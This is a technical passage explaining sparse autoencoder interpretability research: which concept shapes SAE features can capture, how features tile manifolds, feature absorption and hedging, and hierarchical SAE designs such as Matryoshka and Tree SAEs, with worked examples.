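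Overlap between concepts is harder to deal with than crowding. Zhang and colleagues tested approximation, which also counts errors in the empty space around the data, on a second artificial dataset whose clusters overlapped. For a cluster that overlapped one other, F1 rose from 0.710 with one ReLU feature to 0.928 with four. For a cluster that overlapped three others, it rose from 0.283 with one feature to only 0.626 with five.

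### How many features a shape needs

ReLU features can approximate a concept as closely as one likes if and only if the concept is convex, apart from differences that have zero probability under the test distribution. How many features this takes depends on the dimension. Suppose the concept lies in a flat subspace of $r \ge 2$ dimensions, the test distribution covers that subspace without gaps, and $K$ is a convex shape whose boundary is smooth and curved everywhere. For large enough $m$, some combination of at most $m$ features then has an error of at most

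$$\Pr(C \,\triangle\, K) + A_K\, m^{-2/(r-1)}.$$

The first term is the probability that an input belongs to only one of $C$ and $K$. Adding features can't reduce it for a given $K$. The second term shrinks as flat boundaries fit the curved surface of $K$ more closely. The constant $A_K$ depends on $K$, the dimension and the test distribution.

For a disc, $r$ is 2 and the second term falls as $1/m^2$. A regular hexagon drawn around a disc has 10.3% more area than the disc, and a regular 12-sided polygon has 2.3% more, so doubling the number of sides cuts the excess by a factor of about four. In higher dimensions, each additional feature helps less.

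| Dimension r | Increase in features that halves the second term |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 2.8 times |
| 8 | 11 times |
| 16 | 181 times |

Zhang and colleagues checked the rate by constructing boundaries around artificial concepts in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, without an SAE. The error fell as fast as the formula predicts, and sometimes faster. With trained SAEs, it fell quickly over the first few features and then leveled off. On the overlapping clusters, the constructed boundaries reached an error of 0.0142, the limit Zhang and colleagues calculated for a convex shape. The best trained ReLU SAE stopped improving after three or four features, with an error of 0.0235.

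The width of an SAE also limits how many concepts it can tell apart. If every concept has its own set of at most $q$ features, out of $d$ in the dictionary, the number of concepts can't exceed the number of such sets:

$$|\mathcal{C}| \le \sum_{j=1}^{\min(q,d)} \binom{d}{j}.$$

With 4,096 features, the limit is 4,096 concepts for single features and about 11 billion for sets of up to three. To represent $|\mathcal{C}|$ concepts with sets of up to $q$ features, the width $d$ must be at least roughly $(q!\,|\mathcal{C}|)^{1/q}$ when $q$ is small compared with $d$. A million concepts would need a million features if each had its own, but only about 1,400 if pairs were enough. These limits are generous because they count every set, even those whose features are never active together. In a Top-K SAE, this includes every set of more than $k$ features, since at most $k$ can be active at once.

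### Every design assumes a geometry

If the activation rule determines which shapes a feature can have, choosing an SAE design means guessing the shape of the concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by describing common activation rules as projections, which replace the list of scores with the nearest list of an allowed kind. In the earlier three-feature forward pass, the scores for the input $(3, 1)$ were 2.5, 0.5 and −3.1. ReLU allows any list without negative numbers, and the nearest one is 2.5, 0.5, 0. Top-K with $k = 1$ allows only lists with no negative numbers and at most one positive number, so the nearest one is 2.5, 0, 0.

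One way a concept can break an SAE design's assumptions is that no flat boundary separates it from other concepts, for example because they differ only in magnitude. Suppose "warm" has the activation vector $(1, 0)$, "hot" $(2, 0)$ and "scalding" $(3, 0)$. No single ReLU feature can be active on "hot" alone, but two features can identify it if "hot" is the only one of the three that activates both. A Top-K SAE without biases selects the same features for all three, because scaling the input scales all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. Top-K handles concepts that differ in angle much better, since the region where each feature is active is a union of pyramid-shaped wedges with their tips at the origin.

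The second is that concepts may need different numbers of dimensions. A Top-K SAE with $k = 4$ allows four features whether the input needs one direction or ten. ReLU and JumpReLU can adapt because the number of active features varies from input to input. JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that sets a score to zero unless it exceeds a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

| Design | Shape of a feature's region | Concepts without a flat boundary | Concepts of different dimensions |
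|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Half-space | No | Yes |
| Top-K | Union of wedges | Partly, if they differ in angle | No |

Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to handle both kinds of concept. It gives each feature a learned point $w_i$ and scores the feature by its distance from the input:

$$a = \text{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\,\|x - w_1\|^2,\; -\lambda\,\|x - w_2\|^2,\; \dots\big)$$

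Sparsemax replaces the scores with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Suppose three features have points at 0, 2 and 4 on a line, and $\lambda = 0.5$. At $x = 2$ only the middle feature is active, and at $x = 1$ the first two each have an activation of 0.5. The middle feature is active only between 0.5 and 3.5. A single SpaDE feature can therefore have boundaries on both sides, and the number of active features can vary.

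"Projecting Assumptions: The Duality Between Sparse Autoencoders and Concept Geometry" tested several SAE designs on artificial data and on the activations of real networks. SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit the assumptions built into their designs, while SpaDE, the design introduced in the paper, recovered concepts that the others didn't. A researcher who can't find a feature for a concept should therefore try another design before concluding that the network doesn't represent it.

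SpaDE has drawbacks too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained several designs on Llama-3.1-8B. SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the standard designs. They also give a theoretical reason to expect problems with any dictionary of points whose activations must add up to 1. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of a part for the weekday and a part for a color. A point near such vectors represents a pair such as "Monday and red", so it can't be close to the weekday part alone. Ordinary decoder directions avoid this problem because the weekday and the color can have separate features that add up.

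### Concepts that vary continuously

Temperature, age and a word's position in a line of text vary continuously, and the days of the week form a cycle. A network may represent such a concept along a curve or curved surface, called a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues looked for manifolds in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences such as "They are 40 years old" with different values filled in. The activation vectors formed a circle for days of the week, a helix for years and a curved surface for colors. When the researchers moved an activation vector along one of these manifolds, from one value's average position to the next, the model's output changed smoothly, so the network does seem to use the shape.

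A ReLU feature can match an arc of a circle. On a circle of radius 1, a feature with a direction of length 1 and a bias of −0.90 is active wherever the input is within about 26 degrees of that direction. That arc spans 52 degrees, or about a seventh of the circle, so seven such features, one for each day of the week, would roughly cover the circle. Covering a manifold with local features in this way is called tiling.

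Four feature directions (up, down, left and right) are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at a time, so good reconstruction doesn't require tiling. But each added feature still lowers the loss a little, because it reduces the sum of activations, which the loss penalizes. If the directions are evenly spaced and each point is reconstructed from its two nearest neighbors, the average sum is 1.27 with four directions, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24.

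Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. For example, suppose two perpendicular directions span the plane of the circle, and activations can be positive or negative. The penalty shrinks each activation by $\lambda$, so points in the upper right quarter that aren't too close to an axis have an error of $(\lambda, \lambda)$, which has length $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$ and lies along the diagonal. Adding a diagonal direction removes error at a rate of $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$ per unit of activation, while the penalty adds only $\lambda$, so the loss falls. The proof applies to the penalty on the sum of activations but not to Top-K.

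Top-K has a different reason to split a concept. Suppose a concept fills part of a subspace of $p$ dimensions, and at most $k < p$ features may be active for it. Dalili and Mahdavi show that reconstructing every instance of size $t$ to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(p-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ is a constant. For a four-dimensional concept, halving the error multiplies this minimum by eight if one feature may be active, but only by two if two may be. With four active features, four directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction. The bound requires the instances to fill out a patch of the subspace. A circle does this in its plane, but a thin curve winding through five dimensions doesn't, so the bound says nothing about such a curve.

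### Does tiling use up the dictionary?

Features that tile a common concept are not available for rare ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as dividing $N$ features among concepts to minimize the total loss. In their model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a concept with $n$ features is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, adding features to a concept keeps lowering its loss even after it has many.

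If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to the width. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an SAE ten times as wide covers only 5.4 times as many concepts. A single manifold can cause the problem. In a simulation where the most common concept was a manifold and every other concept needed only one feature, an SAE with 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts, because the other 97 million features all tiled the manifold.

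The simulation shows how severe the problem could be, but Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs are in this regime, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real network. Their experiments on artificial shapes give mixed evidence. When ReLU SAEs were trained on a circle, the loss kept falling as the number of features grew into the dozens, and on some other shapes into the thousands. But when the points' distance from the center also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs didn't tile the shape, and adding features soon stopped reducing the loss.

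A likely reason is that a flat boundary cuts off arcs of different widths on circles of different radii. The feature with a bias of −0.90 is active on 52 degrees of a circle of radius 1, on 127 degrees of a circle of radius 2, and nowhere on a circle of radius 0.5, so it can't mark off "Monday" at all three radii. If real concepts vary in strength as well as in value, which seems plausible, they may take up far fewer features than the simulation suggests.

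### What SAEs do with manifolds in practice

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of features is active everywhere on the manifold, and their directions span the subspace that contains it. In shattering, almost completely different features are active in different parts of the manifold. In dilution, which lies between the two, different parts share some active features, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

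In an artificial test, Top-K SAEs with 512 features were trained on sums of points from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with $k$ near 4. A lower $k$ shattered the manifolds, and a higher $k$ diluted them.

Researchers trained five standard SAE designs for Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 features each. They then added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance in the manifold. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, which indicates dilution. Someone who looks for "the temperature feature" in these SAEs will find several partly redundant features, each covering part of the range.

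The features for years show how combining features can help identify a concept. Most of the SAEs had some features that were active on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. In principle, ten features for the last digit and ten for the decade could single out any of 100 years if one of each had to be active. A researcher who ranks single features by their F1 for "1987" would find only features that score poorly. For days of the week, by contrast, individual features specialized in single days. The shape of each feature's region depended on the SAE design, with straight borders for ReLU and wedges for Top-K.

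Tiling may also explain some of the instability between SAEs, since a circle can be cut into arcs in many equally good ways. Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAE designs and found that their decoder directions matched poorly, but their activations on inputs from a single manifold had very similar overall structure. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features span a subspace that stays much the same from run to run.

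If the meaningful unit is a group of features, the next problem is finding the group. Features that tile a manifold needn't have similar directions, so cosine similarity is a poor guide. Bhalla and colleagues instead fit an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, to which features are active together. With $s_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't, the probability $p(s)$ of a whole pattern of activity satisfies

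$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each feature is active. After accounting for all other features, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be. Either sign can indicate a shared manifold. For example, features for Monday and Tuesday can have a negative coupling even if they share a manifold, because they rarely occur on the same token.

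In a test on nine features, three each for days, colors and temperature, the couplings grouped the features correctly and cosine similarity didn't. A simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, worked about as well as the couplings. Applied to a whole SAE without labels, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colors and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The nine-feature test is small, and Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training a workaround.

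### Features with more than one direction

A more thorough solution is to give each feature several directions from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into blocks of a few directions each. In the simplest version, the encoder gives every block $g$ a short list of numbers $z_g$, which may be negative, and keeps the $k$ blocks whose lists have the greatest length $\|z_g\|$. The reconstruction is the sum of their contributions:

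$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g\ \text{kept}} D_g z_g$$

The columns of $D_g$ are the directions in the block. The length $\|z_g\|$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and the entries of $z_g$ give the input's position on the manifold.

Blocks can also have activation regions that ReLU features can't. Suppose the days of the week form a circle and text that mentions no day lies at its center. The region where a set of ReLU features are all active is convex, so if it contains the whole circle, it also contains the center, and using it to detect "some day of the week" causes false alarms there. A block can avoid these false alarms because the length of $z_g$ can be large all the way around the circle and zero at the center. In a real network, mentioning a day may also shift the activation vector in some other direction, in which case a single ReLU feature would be enough.

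On artificial sums of manifolds, blocks explained 93 to 97% of the variance of the manifold they matched, out of a possible 99%, while the features of a Top-K SAE explained 53%. The test allowed only one unit per concept, which put the Top-K SAE at a disadvantage because a single direction cannot explain more than half the variance of a circle.

Fel and colleagues therefore also compared how many bits are needed to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy, including those that identify the active units. Identifying 8 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 89 bits. If each block has four directions, identifying the same 32 directions individually out of 32,768 takes about 362 bits. On the image model DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used about three on average. Blocks also did better than ordinary SAE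 features at classifying ImageNet images with one unit per class, at every sparsity tested.

The clearest example comes from InceptionV1, where earlier researchers had found neurons that detect curves in particular orientations. Each neuron or Top-K feature responded to a narrow range of orientations, while a single block was active on all of them. Three periodic patterns, repeating once, twice and three times in a full turn, made up 89% of the block's variance. The pattern that repeats twice may explain why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and the same curve rotated 180 degrees.

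For language models, Dalili and Mahdavi use groups of directions and add a penalty that discourages unneeded dimensions. In Mistral-7B, they found 77 features of an ordinary SAE and 8 of their groups that respond to the names of months. Twelve of the 77 features made up 28% of the total activation on those words, while two of the groups made up 67%. A single group represented all twelve months in a ring, in calendar order. Each group contains several directions, so these counts exaggerate how much more compact the groups are. On GPT-2, with matched budgets, a few numbers from the groups predicted the members of a family of concepts more accurately than a few from an ordinary SAE, but the groups reconstructed the activations less well.

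To detect a single value within a block, such as Monday in a block for the days of the week, a researcher still has to draw a boundary inside the block using labeled examples. An ordinary SAE that has tiled the circle may already have a feature for Monday. Blocks are the better choice when the concept is the whole range, or when the exact value matters, as it does for a temperature or a date.

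## When a specific feature silences a general one

An SAE feature can miss part of its concept even when a linear boundary separates the concept almost completely from everything else. For example, a linear probe can usually tell from a token's activation vector whether the token starts with s, but an SAE feature that is active on most words starting with s may be inactive on "short". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced such misses to more specific features that activate in place of the general one, and called the effect feature absorption.

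### Splitting and absorption

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a larger SAE replace one broad feature of a smaller SAE. Splitting can be harmless. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase l and another for those that start with a capital L. Anyone who wants to find all tokens starting with the letter can check whether either feature is active. To detect splits, they trained sparse probes on increasing numbers of features. If adding one feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they treated that as a sign that the concept had split.

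Absorption leaves gaps that are harder to find. The general feature for "starts with s" is inactive on some words that start with s, and a narrower feature supplies the "starts with s" direction along with its own. The general feature still looks correct because its strongest examples all start with s.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. $f_1$ represents "starts with s", and $f_2$ represents whatever else distinguishes words that start with "st". The activation vector is $f_1$ for "sand" and $f_1 + f_2$ for "stone". Two dictionaries can reconstruct both vectors perfectly.

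| Decoder directions | Activations for "sand" | Activations for "stone" | Sum for "stone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The second dictionary uses one active feature for "stone" instead of two, so its sparsity penalty is lower. Its general feature has to be inactive on "stone". The encoder weights $f_1 - f_2$ do this by giving "sand" a score of 1 and "stone" a score of 0.

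Chanin and colleagues prove that every step towards absorption helps. For a degree of absorption $\delta$ between 0 and 1, let the encoder weights be $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and $f_2$, and the decoder directions $f_1$ and $f_2 + \delta f_1$. The reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$, while the average sum of activations is

$$p_{\text{other}} + (2 - \delta)\,p_{\text{st}},$$

where $p_{\text{st}}$ is the share of tokens that start with "st" and $p_{\text{other}}$ the share that start with s and some other letter. The sum falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. The proof lets the second decoder direction grow longer than 1, which most trainers forbid. But with its length fixed at 1, the feature needs an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for "stone" at full absorption, which is still less than 2. Top-K SAEs have no penalty to lower, but absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another feature,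 which can reduce the reconstruction error.

Training does lead to this solution, at least on artificial data. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four features on sums of four perpendicular directions. When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned a separate feature for each. When one concept occurred only together with a more common one, the common concept's feature was inactive whenever the rarer concept was present, and the decoder direction of the rarer concept's feature contained both concepts' directions.

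In less tidy data, the general feature may only weaken. In one run, the common concept's strength varied around 1. When both concepts had strength 1, the general feature's activation was 0.22 instead of 1, and it dropped to zero when the common concept's strength was 0.75. In another run, the rarer concept occurred alone 5% of the time, and the general feature's activation fell only to 0.67 when both concepts were present. These weak activations count as hits at a threshold of zero, but a higher threshold could turn them into misses.

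### First letters in Gemma

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept with unambiguous labels and obvious special cases, so they used the first letters of words. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the new word's activation vectors, holding out 20% of the words for testing. They then took the SAE feature whose encoder weights had the highest cosine similarity with that letter's probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

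None of the SAEs matched the probe's F1. Letter features in low-L0 SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall, and those in high-L0 SAEs tended to have the reverse. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half, but Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because results varied between individual letters.

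The word "short" shows how recall is lost. In an SAE at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, the feature for words starting with s had an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A feature for variants of "short" activated instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for s, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with s" direction.

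The contribution could have been a geometric coincidence, so they tested whether the model relied on it. They subtracted the other letters' average score from the correct letter's score, and measured how much this difference dropped when they set one feature's activation to zero. On "short", removing the "short" feature had a far larger effect than removing any other. When they removed the probe's direction from that feature's decoder direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model therefore got the letter s from the "short" feature's small component along the probe direction, not from the rest of the feature.

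They turned this test into a detection rule. The rule applies to words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features for the letter are inactive. Such a word counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest causal effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the second-largest. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including their own ReLU and Top-K SAEs for other small models.

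The rule underestimates how often absorption occurs, as its developers acknowledge. It ignores words on which the main feature is weakened but not silenced, and words for which several features share the absorbing. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the word's own activation vector has little effect on the model's output.

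### The later detection rule

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark that scores SAEs on eight measures, widened the rule to cover partial absorption, several absorbing features and all layers. Zhang and colleagues took their thresholds from it. In their version, a token counts as absorbed if the probe is right, none of the letter's main features is active, and some other active feature meets two conditions:

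- Its decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe's direction.
- Its contribution along the probe's direction is at least 40% of the activation vector's own component in that direction.

Suppose the activation vector has a component of 5 along the probe. A feature whose decoder direction has length 1 and a cosine of 0.12 with the probe contributes 2.4 of that 5, or 48%, when its activation is 20, so the token counts as absorbed. At an activation of 15, the feature contributes 36% and the token doesn't count.

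The cosine condition is weak by itself, since more than one in ten random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space would pass it. The 40% condition therefore does most of the filtering. The calculation replaces the causal test, so it can show that a feature supplies the letter's direction but not that the model uses it.

Labels and activations may be enough to measure absorption. Zhang and colleagues also measured the share of tokens on which a letter's main features were all inactive but another feature was active. The other feature counted only if at least half of the tokens that activated it began with that letter. Across Top-K SAEs, this share had a correlation of 0.975 with the absorption rate from the probe rule.

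### How absorption varies with width and L0

Among the 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B that Zhang and colleagues examined, the wider and sparser ones had more absorption. The absorption rate, averaged over the 26 letters, reached 22% to 32% in Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features and an L0 of 20 to 40. No Top-K SAE with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%.

ReLU SAEs had absorption rates of at most 7.8%, partly because some had little to absorb. Where L0 was below about 50, even the best features for a letter were active on only 9% to 70% of its tokens, and no other feature supplied the letter's direction on the rest. Absorption requires a general feature, so a low absorption rate is reassuring only if recall is high.

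The next table shows what else changes with L0. It describes the main feature for a letter in four Top-K SAEs. Values are averaged over letters, except for the absorption rates, which pool all tokens, so the 41% in the second row is higher than the average over letters. A narrower feature is any other feature with at least half of its tokens in the letter.

| Width and L0 | Main feature active when a narrower one is | Precision | F1 | Absorption rate |
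|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000, L0 40 | 65% | 0.58 | 0.68 | 4% |
| 65,000, L0 40 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 | 41% |
| 65,000, L0 160 | 91% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 3% |
| 65,000, L0 640 | 99% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0% |

Raising L0 from 40 to 160 in the wide SAE nearly eliminates absorption, but precision falls by almost half. At an L0 of 640, the typical main feature is active on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters, so the letter features are nearly useless. A researcher who chose among the four SAEs by absorption rate alone would pick this one, even though the narrow SAE has the best F1.

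Top-K SAEs also differ from the encoder in the derivation, which silences the general feature by pushing its score down to zero. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which only a narrower feature was active. With $k = 20$, the general feature's score was still positive on 85% to 96% of them, compared with 2% to 12% for a random feature, but it wasn't among the 20 highest. It was usually far below the cutoff, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900 when $k$ was 80 or more. This is consistent with the derivation, since partial absorption leaves the general feature with a small positive score, and Top-K sets any score outside the $k$ highest to zero.

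### Is the absorbing feature a special case of the general one?

In the original account, absorption happens within a hierarchy. Every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so a feature for "st" can safely include the direction for "s". Zhang and colleagues argue that most real absorbing features are not special cases of the general feature. They arranged features in a lattice, which orders sets by containment, and found 7,067 absorbing features in 31 of the SAEs. None lay inside the main feature for the letter, and for 99.99% neither feature contained the other.

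This count is weaker evidence than it looks because the original account predicts the same result. If a specific feature fully absorbs a general one, the two are never active together, so their activation regions can't be nested even if the concepts are. A better test is whether the absorbing features activate only on tokens that start with the letter. About half of the tokens they activated on didn't.

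The clearest example comes from the narrow SAE with an L0 of 40. Its main feature for s missed 682 test tokens. Other features absorbed 486 of these, and one feature alone absorbed 306. That feature responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with s. Other absorbing features respond to a word and its translations. One is active on "home", "hogar" and "hjem", but also on the German "zuhause", which doesn't start with h.

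The derivation doesn't explain such features well. A feature that always adds the direction for s would also add it to tokens that don't start with s, making the reconstruction less accurate. Absorption was already partial in the artificial test where the rarer concept occurred alone only 5% of the time, and 44% is much higher.

Part of the mismatch probably comes from using the human label. Gemma's letter features seem to respond to a letter near the start of a token. Each was active on 25% to 90% of the tokens with its letter in second place, but on only 3% to 27% of the tokens with its letter in neither of the first two places. In "estanding" and "isStatic", s is the second letter. If the network's own concept is "s near the start", the 56% understates how much the "st" feature overlaps with it, though "RestController", where s comes third, still doesn't fit.

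The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The saving in sparsity explains why one active feature replaces two, and the "short" feature, which responds to variants of a single word, fits the strict hierarchy well. But overlap between concepts appears to be enough for absorption, so a search for the cause of an "animal" feature's misses should include features for farming or zoos as well as those for cows and tigers.

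They may have to check many absorbing features. In the wide SAE with an L0 of 40, a letter had about 79 on average, and it took 26 of them to account for half the absorbed tokens. Many misses also have causes other than absorption. Across the SAEs, only 19% of the tokens that a letter's feature missed were absorbed. Among Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-" that the probe classified correctly but the feature for b missed, one in 84 was absorbed.

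### A hierarchy of the network's own

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether SAEs preserve human hierarchies more generally. They collected 1,628 concepts, mostly about spelling but also word lists such as weekdays and months, and matched each to the smallest feature active on at least 70% of the concept's examples. Across the 36 SAEs, this gave 58,104 cases in which one concept contains another. The matching features were nested in the same way in only 0.8% of these cases. In 39%, both concepts matched the same feature, and in 29% they matched different features that weren't nested. In most of the remaining cases, at least one concept had no matching feature.

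The cases with different features are the most informative. They made up 27% of the total for prefixes within letters. Replacing the prefix with an equally large random set of words that start with the same letter reduced the figure to 1.4%, so the method of matching doesn't explain the result. In one SAE, tokens that start with "tw" led to the feature for w, not the one for t. This makes sense if the features mean "w near the start" and "t near the start", because "tw" belongs to both and the w feature happened to be smaller. "tw" therefore has two parents here, rather than the single parent it has in the tree of a human spelling hierarchy.

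Some of the SAEs' own hierarchies make sense to people. When one feature lay inside another that was active on fewer than 1% of tokens, the narrower concept was a kind of the broader one in 70% of the pairs tested. For example, features for Reuters and CNN lay inside one for news media. But 87% of nested features lay inside a feature active on at least 1% of tokens, and when the larger feature was active on more than 10%, only 3% of pairs had this relationship. All these results come from isolated tokens, and the researchers set the thresholds by hand. Hierarchies that depend on the meaning of whole sentences might survive better.

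### Lost features can come back

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg expect absorption to be a passing stage. They extended the recovery principle, by which larger dictionaries recover more of the common concepts, to families of one parent concept and two child concepts. The parent is present whenever either child is, and exactly one child is present at a time. A dictionary of width $m$ then has features that match when the parent and both children are present, provided that

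$$p_i \ge C\,T(\lfloor m/3 \rfloor).$$

Here $p_i$ is the prevalence of the parent, and the tail mass $T$ now counts whole families, each of which needs three features.

This seems to contradict the proof that absorption lowers the loss because the two rest on different assumptions. In that proof, both concepts always have a strength of 1. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg allow the child's strength to exceed the parent's. If "stone" had an s strength of 0.5 and an "st" strength of 1, a feature with the direction $f_1 + f_2$ would add too much of $f_1$, and the general feature couldn't subtract the excess because activations can't be negative. Their theorem also covers only reconstruction with a fixed limit on active features, not a penalty on the sum of activations. Finding out which assumption is closer to the truth for a given pair of concepts requires measurement.

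They illustrate the stages with pets, dogs and cats. If the autoencoder has one feature for these concepts, the best choice is a direction close to "pet" that is active for every pet. If it has two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single feature is active for all pets. If it has three, the "pet" feature returns alongside "dog" and "cat".

The letter "a" followed this pattern in SAEs for the Gemini embedding model. As the SAE got wider, the F1 score of the best feature for words starting with "a" fell and then rose again. The table shows the share of words this feature covered in each of three groups.

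| Width | k | Recall on "ab" | Recall on "ap" | Recall on "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At a width of 2,048, separate features covered 78% to 89% of each group, and their decoder directions contained part of the direction for "a". The general feature still covered every word that starts with "ah", a group that had no separate feature at that width.

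The widest SAE also had four times as many active features, so either change might explain the recovery. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg gave the narrower SAEs the same $k$ of 128, the U disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active features. The Gemma results support this, since a higher L0 nearly eliminated absorption there too. But the general features that returned in Gemma had many more false alarms, and nobody has shown that an even wider SAE would eliminate those false alarms. Embeddings of single words may also be easier to decompose than the activation vectors inside a text-generating model.

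### Hedging in narrow SAEs

An SAE with too few features can distort a general feature in a different way, called feature hedging. If the SAE has room for only one of two correlated concepts, the feature it learns for that concept can also include some of the other concept's direction, because this lowers the reconstruction error.

Suppose "restaurant" is $(1, 0)$ and "menu" is $(0, 1)$. Suppose also that 20% of texts about restaurants mention a menu, and no other texts do. If one feature represents both, the direction $(1, 0)$ always leaves out the menu, and the average squared error is 0.20. The best direction, about $(0.97, 0.23)$, lowers the error to 0.15, and the feature is still active on every restaurant text. But a later text about software menus will have a score of 0.23, and without a negative bias the feature will be active on it too.

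The SAE with 512 features for Gemini shows a similar mixture, although Peng, Kleinberg and Garg don't use the term. Its feature for "a" combined 0.91 of the widest SAE's direction for "a" with 0.11 of the direction for "as", 0.08 of the direction for "ab" and smaller amounts of others.

Hedging comes from reconstruction error, so it should fade when a wider SAE gives the second concept its own feature. But the pressure for sparsity can then cause absorption, which a narrower SAE should reduce. Widening an SAE without raising its L0 may therefore replace false positives with false negatives.

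### Matryoshka and Tree SAEs

If Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are right, ordinary SAEs need only more width and a suitable $k$. Other researchers have changed the SAE's training objective or design to preserve general features at the sizes people use now.

A Matryoshka SAE nests a small dictionary inside a larger one, often with several levels. Training requires each level to reconstruct the activation vector using only the features up to that level. Features for common concepts reduce the error most, so they tend to end up in the innermost dictionary. Suppose the innermost dictionary contains a feature for "starts with s" but not one for "st". If the general feature is inactive on "stone", the innermost dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the feature is active, the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds to the training loss in a way that it doesn't in an ordinary SAE.

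Karvonen and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other designs, using more than 200 SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores and did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0, including how well a single feature predicts a labeled concept. Their advantage grew with width. They were slightly worse on the standard measures of reconstruction and sparsity because their inner dictionaries must also reconstruct the input on their own. The reliability of some of these benchmark scores is in doubt. Each inner dictionary is also a narrow SAE, so the menu calculation applies to it, and training can push its general features to hedge.

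Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, built the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Each feature in a higher layer of the tree has a parent in a lower one, or no parent at all. If feature $i$ has the parent $p$, its activation becomes

$$a_i^* = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_p^* > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A child can't be active without its parent, so it can't absorb the parent completely. As in a Matryoshka SAE, each layer has to reconstruct the input together with the layers below it. During training, the method regularly reassigns children inactive for more than 10 million tokens to parents whose inputs have a large total loss.

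The requirement to reconstruct matters because one feature can be active wherever another is without being a more general version of it. In one of Cao and colleagues' SAEs, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active wherever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. Judged by activations alone, politics would be a kind of time. They therefore also require the parent's decoder direction to point towards the child concept's direction, which they find with a probe. The political feature failed this test, while two features for particular kinds of time passed.

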